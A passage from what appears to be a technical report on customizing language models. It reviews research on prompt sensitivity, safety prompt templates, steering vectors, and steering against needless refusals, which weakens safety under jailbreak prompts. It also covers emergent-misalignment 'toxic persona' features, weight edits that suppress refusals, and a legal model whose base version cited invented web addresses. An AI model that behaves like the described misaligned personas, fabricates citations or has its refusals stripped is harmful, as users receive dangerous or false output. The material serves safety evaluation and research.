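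SFT reduced sensitivity by about 54% to 71% in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was much less sensitive before training, and SFT caused no clear change. However, its sensitivity after training differed reliably depending on whether the training instruction was short or gave a detailed definition of relevance, even though the task was the same. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar but less certain difference, and Mistral-7B did not.

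The scoring method can also change the conclusion. On a second task, judging whether products matched a shopping query, Qwen3-8B seemed to become more sensitive after SFT when it wrote its answers freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels. Formatting errors can't explain the difference, because more than 99.8% of the free answers were valid labels.

Lower sensitivity to rewording can also mean that a model is ignoring its instructions, as Lin and colleagues' Sokoban models partly did. Choi's paraphrases all meant the same thing, so they can't distinguish a model that interprets each wording correctly from one that ignores them all. The contract company could check for this by adding a few instructions that call for a different answer, such as listing only the risks to the buyer. A model that follows its instructions should change its answers for these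 but not for the paraphrases.

A second before-and-after comparison had more encouraging results, though on an unusual skill. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to produce random numbers that follow a stated distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean. One training method used the full set of target probabilities, and the other used sampled numbers. Every training prompt followed the same template. The test used that template and three variations, which put the parameters in JSON, added an irrelevant sentence about the weather, or phrased the request as a question.

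The table gives the lowest and highest KL divergence from the correct distribution across the four versions, so smaller numbers are better.

| Model | Base | Trained on probabilities | Trained on samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2.96 to 4.50 | 0.33 to 0.36 | 0.34 to 0.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.38 to 10.14 | 0.53 to 0.61 | 0.53 to 1.10 |

For all 12 models, the trained version did better on its worst prompt than the base model did on its best. The trained models also varied less across the four versions of the prompt, but Baldelli and colleagues point out that this is partly because their errors were smaller overall. Absolute error matters more for most purposes, but in relative terms Qwen3-1.7B became more sensitive to the prompt when trained on samples. Its error on the worst prompt was about twice its error on the best, compared with 1.2 times for the base model.

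A model can become robust on its new task while getting worse at others. After the same training, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on a 100-question version of GSM8K fell from 62% to 2% or 3%. Rewording the number-generation prompts would not have revealed this drop.

### Different prompts in training and deployment

A prompt template is the fixed text that software wraps around each user's message, including special markers and any system prompt. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that changing the template between training and deployment can be better for safety. The usual advice is to keep it the same, because a change could weaken the skill learned in fine-tuning.

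They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K mathematics problems, using either a plain chat template or one with a safety prompt telling the model to be helpful, respectful and safe. They then tested each version with both templates on mathematics and on 400 harmful requests. The last column gives the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst harm rating, the measure Qi and colleagues used.

| Template in training | Template in use | Mathematics | Harmful answers |
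|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Plain | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No training | Safety prompt | 6.5% | 0% |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Safety prompt | Plain | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Including the safety prompt in both training and deployment gave the worst safety result. Training without the prompt and adding it at deployment kept most of the gain in mathematics and nearly eliminated harmful answers. Lyu and colleagues recommend this approach. They found that it also reduced harm in Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and when models were trained on other data, including medical conversations.

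Changing the template can still damage the new skill. A model trained with the template from the Alpaca dataset solved 34.0% of the problems with that template but only 6.1% with another that also lacked the usual chat markers. The base model had solved 15.3% with the second template, so a company that tested only with that template would have concluded that the training had failed.

The model trained with the plain template was also still vulnerable, even with the safety prompt added. Under an automated attack, it gave harmful answers 15% of the time, compared with 2% for the base model with the same prompt. With the plain template in both training and deployment, the rate was 37%, up from 4%. The safety prompt more than halved the rate of harmful answers under attack but did not bring it down to the base model's level. Tests with ordinary harmful requests had barely revealed this remaining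 vulnerability.

These models are old, and their training was fairly aggressive, with six epochs at ten times the learning rate that Joshi and colleagues later used to limit forgetting on tool use. But Dubiński and colleagues found hidden triggers in much more recent models, which also suggests that the effects of training can be tied to the training prompts. A company that changes its template for safety should therefore test the old template too, especially if users or other software can reach the model without the new one.

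### Steering a model with a vector

Activation steering disturbs the model's internal signals on purpose. It customizes a model without training it, by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the signals at one layer. The usual way to build the vector is from contrasting examples:

1. Write a set of questions, each with one answer that shows the wanted behaviour and one that does not.
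2. Run the model on each question with each answer, and record its internal signals at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the signals for the unwanted answer from those for the wanted one, and average the differences over all the questions.
4. When the model is in use, multiply this average by a chosen strength and add it to the signals at the same layer.

In symbols, with λ for the strength:

v = average of [ signals(question, wanted answer) − signals(question, unwanted answer) ]

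new signals = old signals + λ × v

If the signals were just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for cautious answers and (1, 2) for blunt ones, the vector would be their difference, (2, −1). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 would turn signals of (2, 2) into (3, 1.5). Real models use thousands of numbers per layer, and the company needs access to those numbers, which suppliers of closed models don't usually provide. The company can turn the vector up, down or off at any time. Researchers have also tried writing the effect permanently into the weights.

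Activation steering assumes that a behaviour corresponds to roughly the same direction in a model's activations for every input. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat with 40 datasets covering truthfulness, sycophancy and various personas. For each multiple-choice question, they applied the steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured how strongly the model preferred the wanted answer, and fitted a straight line to the results. An upward slope meant the vector worked for that question, and a downward slope meant it pushed the model away from the wanted answer.

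The average effect hid large differences between questions. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. A small push may leave the preferred answer the same, so the share of answers that changed may be smaller. Still, a company could see the right average effect even if steering was counterproductive for many of its users.

Part of the problem was that the vectors picked up irrelevant features of the questions. Some worked better when the intended answer was option A, and others when it was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the two when building the vectors. In many datasets, much of the variation remained unexplained.

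Tan and colleagues also changed the system prompt or the user's message to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually still worked, but less well on average, particularly in Qwen. They transferred best when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for customization because a company normally wants a vector to produce behaviour the model would not show by default.

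Steering vectors remained unreliable in later work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors built from different types of prompt. All of them raised the average preference for the wanted answer, and they performed similarly, but the share of questions pushed the wrong way still ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Even in the six datasets with the largest average effects, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5%. Checking each input separately is therefore still necessary, and a company should use its own documents because reliability varies so much by task.

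### Steering against needless refusals

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The contract company might have this problem with agreements to sell pesticides or fireworks. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested whether steering could reduce these refusals without making models more willing to help with harmful requests.

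One study compared five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, running each model with and without steering on the same prompts. The tests covered needless refusals, general ability, and harmful requests, both alone and combined with known hostile prompts. Pairing each of 25 hostile prompts with each of 100 harmful requests gave 2,500 combined cases.

The table shows the results for partial orthogonalization, a method meant to protect genuine refusals. It finds the direction in the model's activations associated with needless refusals, subtracts the part that overlaps with genuine refusals, and removes the remaining direction from the activations. Each arrow goes from the unsteered score to the steered score, in percent. Higher is better for all scores.

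| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, ordinary harmful requests | Safety, hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 93 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 91 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 96 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

Under hostile prompts, safety fell by 5 to 30 points in every model with every method. Methods that led models to answer more harmless requests generally caused larger drops. In the first two columns of results, steering looks like a clear improvement. General ability mostly held up, although another method lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points.

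Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in the models' internal activations. When they plotted these in two dimensions, harmful requests with hostile prompts attached lay much closer to harmless requests than ordinary harmful requests did. A vector that makes a model more willing to answer harmless requests would therefore also make it more willing to answer the disguised harmful ones. This explanation is plausible, but a two-dimensional plot of the activations leaves out most of their dimensions, and Goyal and Daumé did not test the explanation by changing the activations directly.

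Comparing each steered model with its unsteered version makes clear that steering caused the loss. Llama 3.2 3B's steered score of 83% might otherwise have looked reassuring, since it was well above the other three models' unsteered scores. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond refusals, or to models with more than 8 billion parameters. Including hostile prompts in the test set used to choose the steering strength might reduce the damage, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the protection might not extend to new attacks.

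### Disturbances nobody has tried

A stress test covers only the disturbances its designers thought to include. In its first week, a contract assistant could encounter long conversations, documents in other languages, bad scans and changed tool definitions (descriptions of which software functions a model can call and how), but none of the comparisons above included any of these.

Some of the experiments on new problems come close to such stress tests. In Wen and colleagues' graphics study, the gap between the largest model's scores on clean drawings and on hand-drawn copies grew from 4 points to 28 after tuning. Some tuned models couldn't handle renamed commands in Sokoban, a change that resembles altering a tool definition. These results are a good reason to test for similar failures, even though puzzles and drawings are very different from contracts.

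The contract company could start with 50 of its held-out contracts and make several versions of each. It could print and rescan one copy, split the payment table across two pages in another, and add a long earlier conversation before a third. If the assistant uses tools, the company could also rename a function and update the description to match. It should run the base model and the customized model on every version and count the risks each model misses, including those it found in the clean copy. Where possible, the company should take these changes from real documents, because a simulated scan may lack the errors its own scanner makes.

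Hostile inputs need more caution, because attackers look for whatever the tests missed. If the company tried 300 randomly chosen prompts and none caused a failure, it could be about 95% confident that the failure rate for prompts of that kind was below 1%. But an attacker does not choose prompts at random and may need only one that works. The company should therefore also limit what a successful attack can do, for example by having a lawyer check any contract the model reports as free of risks.

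## What has been found inside customized models

To explain why training a model on contracts would affect its arithmetic or its refusals, researchers have to look inside the model, because tests of its answers can't show the cause. They compare its weights or internal signals before and after training, search for circuits (the sets of components that particular tasks depend on), and add or remove directions in the signals to see how behaviour changes. These methods require access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

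### Circuits and forgetting

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and looked for the heads it used to answer them, before and after training.

Their search compares two questions that differ in one respect, such as the molecule they ask about. It gives each head a setting from 0 to 1. At 0, the head keeps its signal from the first question, and at 1 it uses its signal from the second. The search adjusts these settings until the model gives the answer to the second question, while replacing the signals of as few heads as possible. The circuit consists of the heads whose signals were replaced.

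The base model's circuit contained 297 attention heads, about half of the total. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones, while after RL it had about 296 and included 68%. This gap appeared only when the model was trained hard on the new task, answering science questions. When accuracy on those questions was low, the two methods disturbed the circuit about equally, but at the highest accuracy RL kept 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit.

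Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that the RL model also forgot less, even though its outputs were further from the base model's in KL divergence. They used the same base model and the same six retention benchmarks as Shenfeld and colleagues, and their result contradicts the idea that output distance determines how much a model forgets.

It is a weak counterexample, though. The paper gives neither the KL values nor the benchmark scores, and it measures KL on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. Its RL run also starts from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. Still, a model can move a long way in KL divergence just by changing its phrasing, which need not reduce its abilities.

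The circuit explanation is no better established. A random set of 265 heads would include about 46% of the base circuit, so the 52% that survived SFT is not far above chance. Two searches on the same unchanged model might also disagree, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report by how much. They used chemistry questions to find the circuit, so it may have little to do with the older abilities the model lost. A better test would be to put the base model's signals back into the lost heads and see whether the old scores recover.

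### What training adds to the weights

A simpler approach is to subtract the base model's weights from the customized model's. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, call the difference a tuning vector:

tuning vector = customized weights − base weights

They removed this vector from three medical models and tested whether the models still followed a system prompt. The prompt's instructions were to put the reasoning between tags, give the answer in a set format and then stop. Each arrow in the table goes from the medical model's score with the vector to its score without it, in percent.

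| Medical model | Medical accuracy | Reasoning in tags | Valid answer format | Stops after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloe-Beta (Qwen2.5 7B) | 80.2 → 74.4 | 0.6 → 18.5 | 100 → 98.6 | 97.9 → 15.3 |
| MediPhi (Phi-3.5) | 79.3 → 78.9 | 39.5 → 62.0 | 98.3 → 98.5 | 83.2 → 86.1 |
| Aloe-Alpha (Llama 3 8B) | 72.4 → 25.3 | 89.0 → 0 | 99.6 → 54.7 | 41.0 → 0.5 |

By definition, removing the vector restores the base model, so each row should compare the base model with the customized one. The Qwen and Phi results fit this, but Llama's base model scored 69.5% on the same medical tests, not 25.3%, and Tanwar and colleagues don't explain the difference. The Llama row is therefore poor evidence of what medical training added.

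Training changed the Qwen model's ability to stop at the right point much more than its medical accuracy. MediPhi is a closer match for the contract company because its base model already followed instructions. Removing MediPhi's vector reduced medical accuracy very little and made the model more likely to put its reasoning in tags, so the medical training had apparently weakened that tendency.

Tanwar and colleagues added medical and mathematics tuning vectors to Qwen2.5-7B. The combined model beat the medical model on only three of nine mathematics benchmarks, even though the two vectors pointed in unrelated directions and so might not be expected to interfere. This suggests that tuning vectors don't work like separate parts, which would let a company add one for law and another for accounting to the same base model.

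The combined model did much better than the mathematics model on medical tests, but the mathematics model was easy to beat. It had scored 0.2% on one multiple-choice medical exam, far below chance, so it was probably not answering in the required form.

Tanwar and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning mostly adds new directions to the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process each token separately. In two of the Llama model's feed-forward weight matrices, only about 28% of the change lay along directions that the base weights already used. However, these matrices map 4,096 inputs to 14,336 outputs, so the base weights can use at most 29% of the available directions, and a random change would have given about the same result.

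### Which layers change

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared each layer of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning. In the largest model, the similarity between the two versions' internal signals (where 1 means identical structure) stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 by the last layer. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the weights in the last layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

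For school mathematics, training inner layers worked better than training the last ones. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five blocks of layers and used LoRA on selected blocks, keeping the number of trained weights nearly constant. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on GSM8K when they trained a single inner block, compared with 28% when they used LoRA on every layer. In the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, training the best set of inner blocks beat training every layer by only 3 points. The smallest model scored 13.5% when they trained only the last block, compared with 19% when they trained every layer.

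Zhao and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their claim that forgetting occurs mainly in the last layers. Swapping blocks between the base and SFT versions changed MMLU scores by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, which is within ordinary noise. They measured retention by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On IFEval's text, perplexity was 14.54 after training the middle blocks, 14.65 after training the last blocks and 14.70 after training all blocks. It is unclear from differences this small whether a company would notice any forgetting.

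Mukherjee and colleagues also limited the spread of unsafe advice by training only the last layers, so the best layers for learning a task may not be the best for keeping a bad trait from spreading. When the same team steered Qwen2.5-14B without training it, the middle layers had the strongest effect on unsafe advice, and steering later layers did not limit its spread the way training only the last layers did. The layer where steering most easily produces a trait is therefore not necessarily the layer to avoid training.

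### Directions for character traits

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the signals at one layer into a small number of active features. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction.

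The team ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature. Ten features could both make the original model misbehave and reduce misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. They named the strongest feature the "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

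Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many such characters in pre-training. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, because that makes the training answers more likely, and this also brings out the character's other traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the first part of this account. It reports that directions extracted very early in the pre-training of Apertus-8B could still steer the finished, instruction-following model.

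The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The test detected misbehaviour at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. But Wang and colleagues measured the feature after fine-tuning, so a company would have to train the model before getting the warning.

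In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. But only about a fifth of the features they picked as likely causes had such an effect, and the features that had changed most in fine-tuning were no more effective than the others. A large internal change is therefore a reason to run a steering experiment, but isn't enough to show that a feature causes misalignment.

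Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on web pages that strongly activated these features. The models often became incoherent but rarely misaligned. Question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages did cause misalignment, up to 10.8% of the time. The researchers couldn't tell whether the format or the machine-written text made the difference. If it was the machine-written text, this kind of failure may be less likely for the contract company, whose examples come from lawyers.

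### Predicting and preventing a trait

A persona vector is a simpler kind of direction that needs no autoencoder. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes the recipe from *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and others, 2025). Like the recipe for the steering vectors described earlier, it uses contrasting answers, but the model writes them itself. If the contract company worried that its old risk lists played down certain risks, it would prompt the model to play down risks in one set of answers and to do the opposite in another. A judge model would then discard any answers that didn't show the intended behaviour.

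*Concept Influence* (2026) reports that Chen and others could use these vectors to identify fine-tuning data that would produce a trait. Grant and colleagues tested a related method, which predicts a trait by measuring whether the first training updates would push the model's signals along the vector. It worked for an "evil" trait but failed for sycophancy. The measured push was slightly away from sycophancy, but the trained model scored 94.1 out of 100 for it. A company could use such a check to find suspicious data, but a clean result would not mean the data was safe.

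The same vector can help prevent the trait. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector to the model's signals during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the model learns less of it from the training data, as with inoculation prompting. Grant and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first two rows of the table give scores from 0 to 100 for evil answers. The third row gives the share of capitals the model used after training on answers that were all both evil and in capital letters.

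| Training data | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately evil answers | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Extremely evil answers | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Evil answers in capitals: share of capitals | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

Both methods also blocked about half of the harmless habit. Stronger steering nearly eliminated the evil answers but also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. The contract company could similarly lose part of the risk-list format along with the bias.

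Preventative steering had a clear advantage over inoculation prompting when a model already had the trait. When such a model was trained further on extremely evil answers, steering lowered its evil score by 61 points. Inoculation prompting changed the score by less than a point, though using one fixed prompt instead of several reduced it modestly in another test. Steering was much less effective against hallucination, lowering the score only from 99.3 to 86.0. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with inoculation prompting.

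Steering a model away from a bad trait during training can strengthen the trait, because training can compensate by learning more of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* discusses a run from another paper in which steering away from the persona direction raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. This was a single run on a 7-billion-parameter model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

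The training method may also determine whether a persona direction is involved. The same paper describes a comparison on a 32-billion-parameter model, where LoRA training on insecure code used the persona direction but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) suggests that subtle bad examples may cause broad misalignment under LoRA but only local misalignment under full fine-tuning, while openly bad examples may cause broad misalignment under either method. A company that switches training methods should therefore repeat its safety tests even if the data stays the same.

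### Steering written into the weights

Developers can also make steering permanent by editing the weights. To remove a behaviour with direction d, they change each weight grid W that writes to the model's internal signals:

new W = W − d dᵀ W

Here d has length 1, and dᵀW is the part of the grid that writes along d. If the signals were two numbers and d were (1, 0), the edit would set the first row of the grid to zero, so the grid could no longer affect the first number.

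Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such edits survive further training. They edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, either to suppress refusals or to shorten answers, and then fine-tuned them on general data not selected to reverse the edits. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Behaviour | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF |
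|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answer when asked to be brief, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect under SFT and 2% under RLHF. The two runs used different data and settings, so these figures don't show that RLHF weakens edits less than SFT does. About 0.1% of the SFT examples contained written refusals, which trained the model directly against the edit. The RLHF data had a similar share of harmful prompts, but the only pressure to refuse came from low rewards for harmful answers.

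The brevity edit mostly persisted after supervised fine-tuning, probably because little in the data counteracted it. All three Llama models still gave short answers, but SOLAR-10.7B's answers returned to their original length.

The refusal edit itself remained almost unchanged. After SFT, only about 1% of the strength it had removed along direction d had returned, and the average across all runs was 0.4%. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along d than along random directions, but these changes barely resembled the pattern the edit had removed.

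A behaviour can return even while the edit stays in place, because a model may have more than one way to produce it. In the two-number example, suppose later layers produce a refusal when the first number is high. The edit keeps that number at zero, so refusals stop. If the second number also tends to be high for harmful requests, fine-tuning can change the later layers so that they produce a refusal when the second number is high. The model then refuses again, although the first row of the grid is still zero.

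Glass and colleagues did not trace the route their models took, or check whether steering along d again would still suppress refusals. The contract company can't confirm by inspecting the weights that an edit still works, so if its supplier had used an edit to make a model safer, the company would need to test the behaviour again after fine-tuning.

### Evidence of cause

The best causal evidence comes from changing one thing inside a model and comparing the result with a control. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil answers while forcing every update signal to push away from the evil direction. This lowered the evil score after one epoch from 90.0 to 0.5, while doing the same along a random direction had no effect. When they trained on harmless answers and forced the push toward evil instead, the score rose from 0 to 97.7, but the model became much less coherent.

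Evil training data must also work through something other than that direction, because the model still reached 89.6 when Grant and colleagues removed the push along it altogether. Similarly, steering experiments can prove that a direction is able to produce a behaviour, but fine-tuning may have produced it some other way.

Controls are as important as interventions. Tanwar and colleagues switched off the 5% of feed-forward units that were most active on medical text, and medical performance fell by 62.6%. They did not report switching off random units or testing other subjects, so the units may be necessary for everything the model does. Vetter and colleagues also steered with random features as a control. These almost never caused coherent misalignment, which makes the results for the chosen features much more convincing.

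GPT-4o was a leading commercial model when Wang and colleagues studied it, but it is now old. The other models here had at most 32 billion parameters, and the circuit study used only one model, which had 3 billion. Larger models may have more alternative routes to the same behaviour, which would make intervening on any one route less reliable.

If the contract company uses an open model, it could build a few persona vectors and measure the model's activations along them on the same prompts before and after training. If activation rose along the vector for playing down risks, the company would have good reason to read more of the model's answers. Even if nothing rose, it would still need its ordinary tests, because it can only build vectors for traits it has thought of.

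## How Thomson Reuters customized an open model for law

Most of the experiments so far used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the resulting models were for sale. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, has customized a much larger model and put it into a product for lawyers. Chen, Parker and colleagues gave the fullest public account of such a project in *Thomson* (August 2026). The paper includes scores for the base model, an intermediate version called Snowdon, and the finished model, Thomson.

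The Thomson Reuters researchers argue that an organisation with good data of its own can train an open model further to rival the leading commercial ones. They also say their method did this while "almost completely eliminating the forgetting problem", but several of the scores they reported fell after the training.

### The team, the cost and the stages

Thomson started as Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that could already follow instructions and reason before answering. It has 397 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The team also made a smaller version from Qwen3.6-35B and published its weights. The figures below are for the larger model unless otherwise noted.

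No more than three dozen engineers and scientists worked on the models. The work took three months from the first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B and never used more than 368 chips at once. The final training run lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in computing. That was about 1% of the cost of the whole programme, which came to about $40 million including staff, experts' time, outside partners and earlier experiments. Much of the rest paid for research and software that the company can use again.

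| Stage | Chip-hours in the final run | Main protection for older abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Value realignment | 210 | Edits that avoid the most sensitive signals |
| Continued pre-training | 36,300 | General text in a third of the data, then merging with the earlier weights |
| DPO, two rounds | 1,000 | Practice on older skills, then gentler settings |
| RL, two rounds | 50,500 | Training on the model's own answers, with general tasks in the mix |

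At every stage, the team compared the model with its starting point on CapTrack, a retention test built from public benchmarks. CapTrack uses only 10% to 15% of the examples in those benchmarks, which made it small enough to run repeatedly.

### Value realignment

Working with Imperial College London, the team first changed how the model handled political, historical and social topics where credible accounts differ or governments hold official positions. They based their standard on the Public AI Constitution, an openly written set of principles for AI.

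Thomson Reuters first edited the model's weights without any training, much as Glass and colleagues did to suppress refusals. They weakened the direction that separated sensitive prompts from neutral ones and also added a precaution.

Suppose the signals are two numbers and the direction weights them equally. If their strength along that direction is 1, the ordinary edit subtracts 0.71 from each number. If the model's predictions are nine times as sensitive to the second number as to the first, the team's version subtracts about 1.25 from the first and 0.17 from the second. Both edits reduce the strength to zero, but the team's version should disturb other behaviour less. In the team's tests, it reduced unwanted answers by the same amount with 51% to 80% less KL divergence from the base model.

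The next stage was one epoch of DPO. In each pair, the better answer reflected the constitution. Human experts wrote some of these answers and open models generated others. A judge model removed any generated answer that refused to answer or evaded the question.

The result was Snowdon. In the checks the team ran at this point, realignment seemed to have almost no downside. The score for handling contested topics rose by about 75 points out of 100, while the average of 18 ability tests stayed within a point of its starting value and the refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

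### Legal knowledge and merging

Next, the team trained the model on 200 billion tokens selected from more than 19 trillion. About a third was curated company text, such as court decisions, statutes and news. Another third was rewritten versions of that text, and the rest was general text for replay. One rewrite turned a dense opinion on prison transfers into a short lesson with headings, questions and answers, which is closer to the material a model sees in post-training. According to *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026), the team has used less than 10% of the company's content so far. Kardos-Nyheim founded Safe Sign Technologies, the start-up whose team built Thomson.

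This training damaged abilities that the model had gained in post-training. LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training all reduced the damage, but the model learned correspondingly less about law. After post-training, none of these versions did better on law or general ability than a model that had skipped this training.

Merging, which takes a weighted average of the model's weights before and after the training, worked better. If a weight was 0.50 before and 0.90 after, a merge that counts the later model for 30% sets it to 0.62. The team tried four learning rates, four amounts of text and a range of merging ratios, then gave every version the same post-training. Hard training followed by a merge that kept only a small part of the change did better on both law and general ability than gentle training did.

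Joshi and colleagues found that smaller steps prevented much of the forgetting in SFT, but they taught narrow tasks rather than a large body of knowledge. Chen, Parker and colleagues plot the merging results as standardised scores rather than benchmark points, so it is also hard to tell how much merging helped Thomson Reuters.

### Training with the company's search tools

The team skipped a separate round of SFT because it had quickly damaged general abilities in their tests, even with broad data. They used DPO instead, with an added SFT term that was stronger for tasks with one correct answer. The first round combined training on older skills, such as mathematics and safety, with new legal questions.

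For many of the legal questions, the team started from a document written by the company's experts and worked backwards:

1. A model writes a question that the document answers.
2. The model in training starts reasoning about the question without seeing the document.
3. A critic that can see the document gives one hint, such as a missing point or an error.
4. The model continues its reasoning, and the critic gives further hints until the reasoning is good enough or reaches a limit.
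5. The model writes its answer.

The model writes all the reasoning itself, so the text stays close to what it would normally produce. This may also be why on-policy data limited forgetting in smaller models. The team added answers from other models, and a judge that could see the document chose a better and a worse answer for each pair.

To save money, the team did much of their search for the best mix of training data on the 35-billion-parameter model. The mix that worked best for that model was worse for the large model than one chosen by hand. The team found a mix that beat the hand-chosen one only after searching further on the large model. This is a good reason to be careful about applying results from small models to large ones.

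The second round of DPO taught the model to use the company's research system. The system splits a question into topics, sends each topic to a copy of the model with search tools, condenses the documents it finds, and writes a report with citations. In a test on news questions, Qwen3.5-397B had search tools but answered without using them on 81% of first turns. These answers typically cited about seven invented web addresses. The share of first turns answered without searching fell to 14% after the first round of DPO, and the second round included pairs in which only the better answer searched.

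RL started with single steps, such as condensing a document, and moved on to complete research tasks. Judge models scored the answers against experts' criteria, while software checked details such as whether a cited case existed. RL did not penalize the model for moving away from the starting model.

The complete tasks used a single agent, but the product uses several, so the team used 45 questions to test whether the skill carried over to the multi-agent system. The score for claims supported by their citations rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and completeness from 0.71 to 0.79. Conciseness fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.45.

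### Scores before and after

| Test | What the model has to do | Base | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal agent tasks | Carry out legal work as an agent, in a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Political neutrality | Treat political topics even-handedly, in the company's own test | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | Avoid relying on overruled cases and notice missing facts | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
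| Adversarial testing | Respond safely to hostile or misleading prompts | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Long context | Answer questions about very long texts | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Instruction following | Obey instructions on form and content | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Coding | Fix real software and complete command-line tasks | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Factuality | Recall facts and stay faithful to supplied documents | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |

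Thomson beat its base model on 20 of the 25 tests in the full table, including all ten legal ones, and did worse on the other five. The table above includes four of those five. The fifth is mathematics, where the score fell by less than a point.

Chen, Parker and colleagues name coding as the only area with mild forgetting, but robustness fell by 6.4 points, more than the 4.0-point drop in coding. The adversarial score fell by only 2.6 points before rounding, but over 11,167 prompts that means about 743 failures instead of 455. The model kept most of its abilities, which is impressive after so much training, but the phrase "almost completely eliminating" overstates how well it avoided forgetting.

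The average score on the other 24 tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5. Just over half of that rise comes from gains in political neutrality and long context, and the long-context gain is doubtful.

### Gains that may not be new skills

Nearly all of the long-context gain had already appeared in Snowdon, which had been through only a brief realignment on contested topics. That training is unlikely to have taught the model to read long documents. The much smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 73.8 on the same test with no customization. Perhaps Qwen3.5-397B often failed to give a usable answer to a long prompt, and realignment happened to fix this.

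Scores follow the same pattern on ContractScrub, in which a model looks for drafting errors in entire contracts. The base model scored 40.9, Snowdon 55.4 and Thomson 56.3. When the team had the base model write three answers and combine them into a fourth, its score rose by 12.4 points, so it probably had much of the ability before any further training.

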